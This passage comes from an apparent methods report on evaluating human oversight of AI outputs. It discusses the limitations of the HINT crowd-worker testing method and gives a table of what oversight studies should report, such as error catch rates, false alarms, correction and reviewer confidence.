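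The crowd workers used in HINT cannot replace doctors or experienced programmers, and the method needs a task with a clear goal and preferably a known answer. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly failed at the task, which makes the data cleaner but may remove the careless reviewers who let errors through. They ran each of the eight tests only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary. They also showed the reports to 13 people who develop AI features at a large software company. Nine said they would use HINT, but that does not show that it leads to better decisions.

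HINT measures how often people use the AI's suggestions and how well they do overall. It could also test oversight if developers planted errors and recorded which ones people caught. For a web agent, developers could show participants saved runs so that they don't have to wait for the agent to finish. This would be a good way to eliminate weak designs before testing the best ones with their intended users.

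### What every study should report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. Much less would already make studies of oversight easier to compare. The minimum is:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The model, its version, its tools and the dates of the study | To tell whether the results apply to current systems |
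| How many people took part, how the researchers found them, their skill at the task, and any link to the developer | To judge who else the results apply to |
| How many people or tasks dropped out of each group, and why | To detect selection problems |
| Where the errors came from, what share of outputs were wrong, and how often people caught each error | To separate good reviewers from easy errors |
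| Who decided what was correct, and how often they agreed | To tell missed errors from disputed answers |
| Results for people without the tool and for the AI alone | To see whether the tool and the person each add anything |
| The number of wrong and right outputs that people accepted and rejected | To calculate catch rates, false alarm rates and sensitivity |
| How many wrong results people put right, and how many right results they spoiled | To measure correction separately from inspection |
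| Time spent checking and correcting, and the time needed to do the task by hand | To see whether oversight is worth the effort |
| Confidence in each judgment, separately for right and wrong judgments | To find out whether people know when they may have missed something |
| Confidence intervals that allow for repeated judgments by the same people and on the same tasks | To see how much of the difference could be chance |
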